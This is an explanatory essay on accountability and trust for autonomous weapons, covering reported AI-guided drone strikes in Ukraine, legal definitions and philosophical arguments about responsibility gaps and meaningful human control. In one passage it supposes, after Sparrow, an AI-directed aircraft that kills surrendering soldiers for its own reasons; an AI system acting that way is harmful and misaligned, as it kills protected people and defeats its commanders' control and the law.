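# Accountability for autonomous weapons and its role in public and institutional trust

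## Autonomous weapons and what it means to answer for them

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Simple ones have existed for a long time. Landmines explode when someone steps on them, and some warships have guns that automatically aim at and shoot down incoming missiles. Newer weapons use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets through a camera, and drones that do this have reportedly killed people in Ukraine. When an autonomous weapon kills someone it should not have killed, it may be unclear who must explain the death and who has the standing to demand an explanation. Philosophers, lawyers and armed forces discuss this as a problem of accountability. It also affects trust, because citizens, soldiers and allied governments have to decide whether to rely on weapons whose individual strikes no person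 chooses.

### Two reported cases

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), Ukrainian officers and drone experts said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely a propane tank, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone never reached a tank because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building beside the station.

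So somebody decided during development that propane tanks were targets, and operators later chose the station. The software chose which object to attack, and no operator could have overruled it, because the drone had no link to one. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but they also selected a place in a city with people nearby. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing its autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, and on military recruitment centres. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilian objects and requires attackers to spare civilians and take precautions. If the station had no military use, the people who sent the drone there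 did wrong before the software chose anything.

On the facts so far, it is not clear that the drone's ability to choose its own target affected who died in the crash. Nobody has reported that the software mistook a person for a tank, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates can also hit a wall.

Those facts come almost entirely from Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article by an independent Russian news outlet, describes their evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small commercial computers inside the drones, and officials said that unencrypted data on one computer showed which kinds of object the software would attack.

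Radio silence and a missing antenna are evidence against a pilot steering by radio, but they do not rule out a drone flying to coordinates entered beforehand, which is an older and more ordinary weapon. The Ukrainian claim that the drone was autonomous is specific and plausible, but it rests mostly on data that the public knows only from the Ukrainian side's description. Reporters saw the debris of two other drones, and the chip company Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that it had made the computers inside. However, Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The Insider, Meduza and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) all retell the same New York Times report, so they add little support. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that this would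 be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Ukraine apparently used such weapons in a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the east of the country. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays the interview. Ten drones flew to the front line in a mode that let them find and attack targets with no video or connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People then sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

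The evidence for this case is thinner than for the Zaporizhzhia one. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the whole claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. That position looks less firm than it did. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the same press event spoke of talks with companies about loosening the rule, and Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, later said Ukrainian forces are testing AI in Russian-annexed Crimea that selects targets by itself. The deaths near Bakhmut are inferred from what the piloted drones showed afterwards. Soldiers are generally lawful targets, but the law protects those who are wounded or surrendering, and no one was watching to see whether these men were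 either.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates such a weapon, it attacks when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or precisely when and where. This uncertainty makes accountability hard, more than the sophistication of the software does. The definition does not require AI, and the ICRC counts mines and some ships' missile defences as autonomous weapons.

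In a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video, picks the target and steers. In many drones used in Ukraine, the pilot picks the target, then software locks on to it and completes the flight. The ICRC leaves these partly automated drones out of its definition of autonomous weapons because a person still chooses what they hit. It also leaves out weapons that only navigate by themselves.

Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built and the US military is adopting, connects operators with sensor feeds and algorithms to help them make decisions. Excluding such tools makes sense for accountability because somebody approved each strike, and an inquiry can ask that person why. This is true even though a tired officer who approves recommendations by the dozen may exercise very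 little judgment.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on a single step of its operation. The law lecturer Elliot Winter notes in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that the US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words as the ICRC. Winter's example is Bullfrog, a system that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. A gun like that meets the definition only if it also fires without a person's approval.

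Governments have been working on a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) circulated a draft in December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). It describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target. Without that clause, Russia could reply in a case like Zaporizhzhia that its operators had chosen the target themselves by programming in a gas station.

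The ICRC (2026), in a working paper for the group, called the draft report's definition workable and urged states not to weaken it. The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Turkey joined the consensus but said, according to another United Nations transcript, that it considers the definition descriptive and without effect on later understandings. None of this is binding law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain unsettled, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

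### The people in the chain

No person picks the individual target of an autonomous weapon, but many people make decisions that shape what it hits.

- **Legislators** vote the money and can set limits on what the armed forces may field.
- **Procurement officials** write the requirements, choose the supplier and decide how many errors are acceptable.
- **Designers** settle which objects the software will attack, which examples it learns from and what it does when it is unsure.
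- **Testers** find out where the weapon works and where it fails, and report the limits to those who will use it.
- **Commanders** decide to use it in a particular place, at a particular time and for a particular purpose.
- **Operators** enter the area and the type of target, launch the weapon and, if it has a link, can call it off.

Suppose the Zaporizhzhia drone's software steered badly among buildings. A designer might have known this and judged it tolerable. A tester might have flown the drone only over open fields. The commander might have read a test report that did not mention streets, and the operator might have known only how to load a destination. All four would have contributed to the deaths, and the designer, who understood the weakness best, would have been furthest from the decision to launch. Nobody outside Russia knows whether anything like this happened.

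Proposals for controlling these weapons also depend on several people. According to Winter, the chair of the UN expert group asked in April 2026 for a responsible chain of command, effects that people can adequately anticipate, mission parameters that the weapon cannot significantly alter, a way to deactivate it in time, and a defined perimeter. Commanders can set the perimeter, but only designers can keep the weapon from altering its parameters, and nobody can anticipate its effects unless the testers do honest work. A chain of command runs through the armed forces, however, and the engineer who trained the software may be a civilian at a private company. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the experts' report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. Small Wars Journal includes the manufacturer among those who might be accountable, along with the engineers, the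 commander and the state that authorised the weapon's use.

No one proposes holding the weapon itself responsible. The ICRC's view is that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed a paragraph in the UN draft under which responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Ruling out machines is easy to agree on, but it leaves open whether some strikes fall into a responsibility gap, in which a weapon does wrongful harm and no person can fairly bear responsibility for it.

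### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Arguments about autonomous weapons go wrong because people often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. Responsibility here means the moral relation between a person and an outcome that makes blame or praise fitting. It depends on what the person did, knew and could have done, and it holds even if nobody ever finds out. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation, and it exists only where a legal rule creates it.

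A designer who hid a known fault is responsible for the deaths it causes, even if no inquiry ever questions the designer. A commander who took every reasonable precaution may be accountable for a strike, and have to explain it at length, yet be cleared of blame. The law may also require a government to compensate a family even though no official acted badly. Criminal liability usually requires more, including proof of a guilty state of mind. A minister who promises that "someone will be responsible" for an autonomous weapon could mean any of these, and might be promising compensation without promising that anyone will explain what happened.

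### Bovens's account of accountability

The most useful definition of accountability for this purpose comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that people used the word for almost anything good in government, and proposed a narrow meaning. Accountability is a relation in which an actor (a person or an organisation) must explain and justify some conduct to a forum (another person or body). The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

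Each part of this definition rules something out. A press release does not count, however frank, because the actor must be obliged to give an account. Publishing a report that nobody may challenge is openness but not accountability, because the forum must be able to ask questions. The last part uses "may" deliberately, because a forum that could impose consequences but decides not to has still held the actor to account. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as a ruined reputation.

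In a strike with a person at the trigger, a drone pilot might see a bread truck on a screen, mistake it for an ammunition carrier and fire, killing the driver. If the army then opens an inquiry, the pilot is the actor and the inquiry is the forum.

1. **Explanation.** The pilot has to say what was on the screen and why it justified firing. The truck had left a building that intelligence officers had marked as an arms depot, and it was driving at night without lights.
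2. **Questioning.** The investigators play back the video. They ask why the pilot did not follow the truck for another few minutes, whether anyone else on the crew had doubts, and how old the intelligence was.
3. **Judgment.** They find that the pilot honestly believed the truck was military but skipped a second check that the army's rules require.
4. **Consequences.** The army suspends the pilot and changes how it dates its intelligence. It also sends the file to a military prosecutor, who may or may not bring a charge.

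This works because one person saw the target, formed a belief about it and acted on that belief, so that person can explain why they hit this truck. If an autonomous weapon takes the pilot's place, the operator can explain why it went to that district that night, and the designer can explain how the software learned what a military truck looks like, but neither of them decided to hit this truck. An explanation of that choice would have to come from the weapon's records, if it kept any and they survived.

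The inquiry might also lack power over many of the people it needs to question. Bovens distinguishes several kinds of forum, including parliaments, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and, more loosely, campaigners and the press. Soldiers answer to military inquiries and ministers to parliaments, but a software engineer at a private firm may answer only to an employer unless a court gets involved.

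Bovens discusses a related difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a result, an outsider struggles to find the one who answers for it. A forum can treat the whole organisation as a single actor, call only the person at the top, hold every member equally to account, or judge each person by their own contribution. Holding everyone equally to account is simple but often unjust. Judging each person's contribution is fairest to individuals, but it requires the most information about who did what, and investigators lack that information after a strike that no one watched.

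Neither of the Ukrainian cases has yet led to accountability by Bovens's standard, at least in public. In Zaporizhzhia, the examiners got part of an explanation from debris and journalists published it, but no Russian operator or designer was obliged to answer them. Kokhanovskyy voluntarily gave an account of the Bakhmut test at a press event, but the people there could do nothing more than ask questions. The government that could answer for the test has not confirmed that it took place.

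### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something when it matters, while accepting the risk of disappointment. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance by being competent and honest in the matter at hand. For autonomous weapons, public trust is citizens' willingness to rely on the armed forces and government that use them. Institutional trust is the willingness of soldiers, commanders, parliaments and allied states to rely on the weapons and on those who deploy them.

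Public and institutional trust can differ. A brigade may trust a drone that hits its intended targets, while voters doubt what the defence ministry tells them about it. Trust can also differ from trustworthiness. A ministry that conceals its failed strikes may be trusted more than it deserves, at least until someone discovers them.

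## Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

The idea of a responsibility gap started with civilian machines. In 2004 the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about office lifts, a Mars rover, a program that diagnoses lung cancer and Sony's robot dog. Matthias worried that because such machines learn, neither their builders nor their users can predict what they will do.

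### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, users can learn from the manual what it will do, so those who follow the manual are in control and responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns their house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

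A lift system that learns does not fit this arrangement. It keeps adjusting to the building's traffic by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody ordered the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. Matthias also thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

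The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A neural network that has stopped learning is hard to interpret, but its makers can still test it. Nobody has reported that the Zaporizhzhia drone kept learning after launch. If it did not, its developers could have tested the finished software on any number of pictures of gas stations and counted the mistakes.

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics about how reliably machines perform. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, errors are still possible, so Matthias thinks the figure does not help to settle who is responsible. This dismissal is too quick, because people who know how often a machine fails and use it anyway have made a choice, and others can criticise them for it.

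### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

The best-known version of the argument for weapons comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft knew that the soldiers wanted to surrender and killed them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly take the pilot's place goes roughly like this:

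1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. People can fairly bear responsibility only for what they could control.
3. The designers do not control what an autonomous weapon chooses to attack.
4. The commander who sends it does not control that choice either.
5. The weapon itself cannot bear responsibility.
6. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
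7. So it is wrong to fight with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by appeal to respect, arguing that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Accidents happen in every war, however, so Sparrow condemns only weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find someone responsible. If most wrongful strikes by autonomous weapons come from careless testing or reckless orders, the weapons meet this standard, even if a few deaths leave nobody to blame. Nobody has counted how many strikes have these causes. The premise also seems harsh if an autonomous weapon would kill far fewer civilians than the alternatives. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) later gave more weight to the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings.

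Philosophers have long disputed premise 2, the link between responsibility and control. If two drivers run the same red light and one hits a child, many people blame that driver more, although luck made the difference. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink. If a commander's responsibility can likewise derive from an earlier choice, losing control after launch does not excuse the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose theory of control comes next, build on a related idea, using the terms "tracking" and "tracing".

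Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame the designers. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer takes on the risk. And the more a weapon learns for itself, the less its designers can predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The comparison is weak because designers, unlike parents, choose their creation's goals and sell it to armies. They also decide whether it may keep learning and how it handles uncertainty. And a grown-up child can be held responsible for a crime, whereas a weapon cannot. Sparrow accepts that negligent designers are responsible, so premise 3 covers only those who were not negligent.

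Premise 5, which concerns the weapon itself, is the least open to dispute. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it, and argues that none of these is punishment unless the robot can suffer in a way that moves us. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to die in place of soldiers.

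Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility. Their commanders do not really control them, and Sparrow writes that nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. This conclusion is hard to accept. Most people would blame the adult who gave the child a rifle, all the more because the child could not be trusted with it.

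### The commander who accepts the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues against premise 4. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs a particular truck. The commander did not control the bombing of that truck, because in slightly different circumstances the drone would have bombed another truck or nothing. But the commander did control whether anything in the region was at risk, because without the order no bombs would have fallen.

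Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to make someone responsible. In one example, a killer has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer has no control over which one dies, but nobody would accept that as a defence. Good intentions do not remove the duty to answer for a decision either. In another example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers after an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The decision may have been right, but people can still demand an explanation for it.

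Himmelreich argues that commanders can fairly be blamed for a mistake even if they did not foresee that particular one. Everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and armies test new weapons to find out how often this happens.

Himmelreich's is the best reply to Sparrow, and it uses the statistics that Matthias dismissed. But it proves less than it seems to, because Himmelreich counts people as responsible if they must answer for what they did, even if they deserve no blame. He leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy, how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk, and what changes when a large organisation makes the decision.

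Suppose honest tests show that a drone hits a protected person in one attack in 1,000, that human pilots do worse, and that the commander takes every precaution. The drone then kills a farmer. The commander has to explain the decision and does so well, and nobody is to blame. Sparrow would see a gap in responsibility. But an artillery shell that drifts off course can also kill someone without anyone being to blame, and Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons in particular requires a weapon that makes choices in some stronger sense, like the aircraft that decides against taking prisoners. Nobody has reported anything like that from Ukraine. For the weapons now in use, it makes more sense to ask whether the risk was reasonable. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues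 that people stay responsible if they use such systems to extend their own will.

However, a commander can only judge a risk that somebody has measured. An error rate measured in open fields may not apply in a city, and a software fault can affect every drone of the same model. So the commander's defence depends on what designers and testers did.

### Spreading the responsibility

Sparrow rules out each candidate for blame in turn. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that responsibility in an army never rests with one person, because the chain of command distributes it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, supports a similar view with an American case. On a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Private First Class Steven Green took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived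 his criminal record to enlist him. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill people, and a mental health screening had recorded four statements about killing Iraqis, but the army kept him on duty. Schieman argues that his superiors were to blame for keeping him on duty, and that their blame does not reduce his.

The case is a good analogy for a commander who fields a weapon despite bad test results. It is a weaker analogy for the cases that trouble Sparrow, because Green carried the largest share of the blame, and if a machine takes his place, nobody carries that share. Schieman answers that the machine is a tool, so its users have a greater duty to foresee harm. That may be right, but small faults do not always add up to a large one. A designer who tolerated a weakness and a tester who never flew near buildings may each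 deserve a reprimand, but it is not obvious that their faults together amount to blame for three deaths.

One option is to blame the group. Isaac Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, argues that an organised group can be responsible even when none of its members is. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, also uses a notion of collective moral responsibility, but would still prohibit weapons that act without human supervision and permit only some supervised ones. Blaming groups suits institutions that make decisions together, such as a defence ministry, but it is less clear that a ministry, a brigade and a software company form one group. A group also cannot go to prison, and a fine may fall on taxpayers or employees who did nothing wrong. Matthias now also looks beyond individuals, and argued in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing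 the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapons do, even if nothing else links that person to a particular strike. This removes some of the unfairness that Sparrow feared, because the person has volunteered. It also gives them a good reason to read the weapons' test reports. But while the agreement can oblige them to resign, apologise or pay, it cannot by itself make them guilty of a killing or supply the intent that most crimes require.

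Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022), in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call accepting this responsibility a "moral gambit", in which people take responsibility for a weapon they cannot fully predict and hope that nothing unexpected happens. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit is permissible for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones, so on their view this way of assigning responsibility fails in the cases where people most want it.

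### Wanting someone to punish

John Danaher of the University of Galway pointed out in 2016 that there may also be a "retribution gap", which Himmelreich explains as people wanting to punish someone for a wrong but finding no culpable wrongdoer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a closely related objection to military robots, that nobody would be an appropriate subject of punishment. The retribution gap can exist even if Himmelreich is right about commanders, since victims' relatives may hear a good explanation and still want somebody in prison. An army under pressure could then punish whoever is nearest, such as an operator who only loaded a destination.

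Other philosophers think the worry is exaggerated. Daniel Tigard titled a 2021 paper *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), Tigard proposes a forward-looking, corrective kind of responsibility, while Peter Königs doubts that gaps are a real problem because he thinks existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

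The argument from existing institutions is convincing for lifts. Matthias himself notes that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But this works because the people who benefit from the machine and the people it harms belong to the same society. In Zaporizhzhia a Russian weapon killed Ukrainians, who share no insurance scheme, parliament or court system with the people who sent it. If nobody is to blame for a death in war, the victim's side usually bears the whole loss.

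Too much talk of responsibility gaps can give commanders the excuse that nobody can be responsible for an autonomous weapon. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare (2026)* warns that leaders may use the outputs of machines as "moral insulation" and come to see violence as technically authorised rather than as something they personally did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds, because blame is only part of what can be missing.

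### What the formal results prove

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) analyses responsibility gaps mathematically. It counts someone as responsible for a bad outcome if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others went on to do. Suppose two factories on a river each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its load. The fish die, but neither factory is responsible under this definition. Factory B could not save the fish once A had dumped, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped anyway.

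But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and B would have been responsible if they died. So A is responsible for nobody being responsible for the deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, and with more factories there can be third and higher orders. They prove that if *n* agents act one after another, once each, and know what the earlier ones did, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

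A weapon's chain of command looks like such a sequence but does not meet the model's assumptions. Commanders often do not know what the testers left out, the same people act many times, and the model does not account for chance. Using the model anyway would make it too easy to assign blame. Operators can always refuse to launch, so they would be responsible for every wrongful death, however well someone had hidden the fault from them. Second-order responsibility is still a useful idea. A ministry that fields a weapon without records, or without a named officer to approve its missions, is responsible for the fact that nobody can answer for a strike.

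Jiang and Naumov also report a 2018 theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that vote on several criteria. Suppose three officers vote on whether a building is military, whether it is free of civilians and whether it is worth attacking. Each officer rejects a different criterion, so every criterion passes two to one and the strike goes ahead, although all three officers thought it was wrong. One voter can rarely guarantee a result, so Braham and van Hees ask instead whether people passed up the most effective way to prevent it. They prove that such a procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility (roughly, different people answering for different parts) only if one person dictates the decision.

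A commander who alone decides whether to launch is a dictator in the theorem's sense, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a responsibility gap for the launch. It applies better to committees that choose targets or set acceptable error rates, and it does not depend on whether machines are involved.

The theorem by Tibebu and Shemtaga is about machines. They require a fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

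- Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 1.

The paper then considers a loop in which people and machines react to one another. Each machine's autonomy score is how much it does without human approval multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's, both measured from 0 to 1. The paper proves that if the lowest score in the loop is Λ, no member can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *n* members, the shares of responsibility then total at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For three members, that threshold is about 0.67. If the lowest score is 0.7, the shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth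 of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The proof assumes that each machine's behaviour mixes what a human would approve with what the machine works out for itself, and that the reactions around the loop settle into a stable state. Above all, it requires a loop, so Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt one-way chains at any level of autonomy. A drone that leaves with its instructions and has no link to an operator is part of a one-way chain, so the theorem does not apply to the Zaporizhzhia strike as Ukrainian officials describe it. It might apply to a swarm whose supervisor keeps adjusting orders while the drones adapt, but only if their reactions settle for long enough during combat. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, which checks that the mathematics is consistent but not that it describes any real armed force.

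The conditions are also questionable because they let machines hold shares of responsibility, which hardly anyone accepts for weapons. The cap on each person's share gives implausible results even when no machine is involved. Under the cap, a lone gunner who knowingly takes a one-in-ten risk of shelling a school could bear at most a tenth of the responsibility for hitting it, and nobody would bear the rest. Most people would hold the gunner fully responsible for the reason Himmelreich gives, which is that the gunner chose to take the risk.

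## The control that keeps people responsible: Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account

A gunner who takes a one-in-ten risk of shelling a school knows roughly what the gun can do and who will be blamed if a shell hits the school. People who deploy an autonomous weapon may not know one or both of these things. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the conditions that a weapon and the people around it must meet for somebody to remain responsible for what it does.

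Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, took the phrase "meaningful human control" from politics. Article 36, a British campaign group, had proposed that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, so lawmakers and engineers did not know what to require or build. The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the weapon must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and that they are answerable for it.

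### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an operator can take some part in each attack, as many proposals to keep a person "in the loop" require, without being in control. The operator may influence one stage of an attack but not the stage that matters most morally. For example, someone who can approve or refuse a strike may have no say in how the software distinguishes a soldier from a farmer. The operator may also have too little information, or no real options, as when the job consists of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Even an operator whose decision affects the outcome may be in no state to decide well, or may overestimate what the weapon can do.

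*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), a paper mainly about cars, adds that operators have very little time, can be biased by the way a screen presents information, and tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes. An army could give its operators more time, but it probably automated the work because people were too slow at it.

Keeping a person in the loop can also be unfair to that person. An operator who pressed a button when a light came on may have lacked the knowledge, intent and real choice that criminal courts usually require to convict. A government that keeps operators in the loop so that there is always somebody to blame will either blame them unfairly or see them acquitted.

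### Guidance control

For a better idea of control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to a 1998 theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about the kind of control that makes people responsible for everyday actions. The theory is compatibilist, which means it holds that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes like any other event. It makes responsibility depend on how a decision comes about, so a process that includes a machine might still qualify. Handing a decision to a machine might automatically end responsibility if responsibility instead required a special human power to act outside the chain of causes.

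Fischer and Ravizza call the kind of control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it when the process that leads to their action is their own and responds to reasons, meaning that a strong reason to act differently would change what they do in a wide enough range of situations.

People can lack either responsiveness to reasons or ownership of the process behind their decisions. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that they ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. The process that keeps them indoors does not respond to that reason, so it would be wrong to blame them. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but someone else implanted those reasons. To own a process, people must believe, on the basis of evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone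 who settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the result because they chose to rely on the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then count an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which its users decide and act. They cite a school of cognitive science in which human thinking extends into tools and surroundings, but their argument does not depend on that claim. A commander who launches a drone acts through it, whether or not it is part of the commander's mind. The bigger difficulty is that Fischer and Ravizza considered only a single person. A weapon has designers, testers, commanders and operators, so it might respond to one person's reasons while somebody else has to answer for it.

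### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons. Suppose a tennis fan sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, turns off the television and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Play later resumed and Federer won again. The fan's belief is true and well supported but not knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

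Nozick therefore requires more than a true belief. The person must also be someone who would not believe the claim if it were false and would believe it if it were true. A single correct answer cannot establish either condition, because both concern what the person would believe in other circumstances.

The same test applies to a weapon's sensors. Suppose a commander relies on software to report whether children are near a target. The software tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they were there and not otherwise. A program that always reported "no children" might be right on most nights, but it would not track their presence, because it would give the same report if they were there.

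Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon to respond to moral reasons as well as to facts, but not to understand morality. If the figures near the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the weapon's behaviour should change with them. This responsiveness must also be demonstrable and verifiable, so good behaviour that nobody can check does not meet the requirement.

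A weapon can do well in ordinary tests and still fail the tracking condition. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. To see how far a test score can mislead, suppose testers have 50 photographs of wolves, 48 of them taken in snow, and 50 of huskies, 2 of them taken in snow. The software labels every snowy picture "wolf" and every other picture "husky".

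| | In snow (label: "wolf") | No snow (label: "husky") |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wolves | 48 right | 2 wrong |
| 50 huskies | 2 wrong | 48 right |

The software scores 96 out of 100. If the testers show it 50 new pictures, all of huskies in snow, it labels every one a wolf and scores zero. The software is the same in both tests, so its score depends on the pictures as well as the software. Himmelreich argued that commanders are responsible for the risks they choose to run, but a commander who reads "4% errors" in a test report may be running a much larger risk without knowing it.

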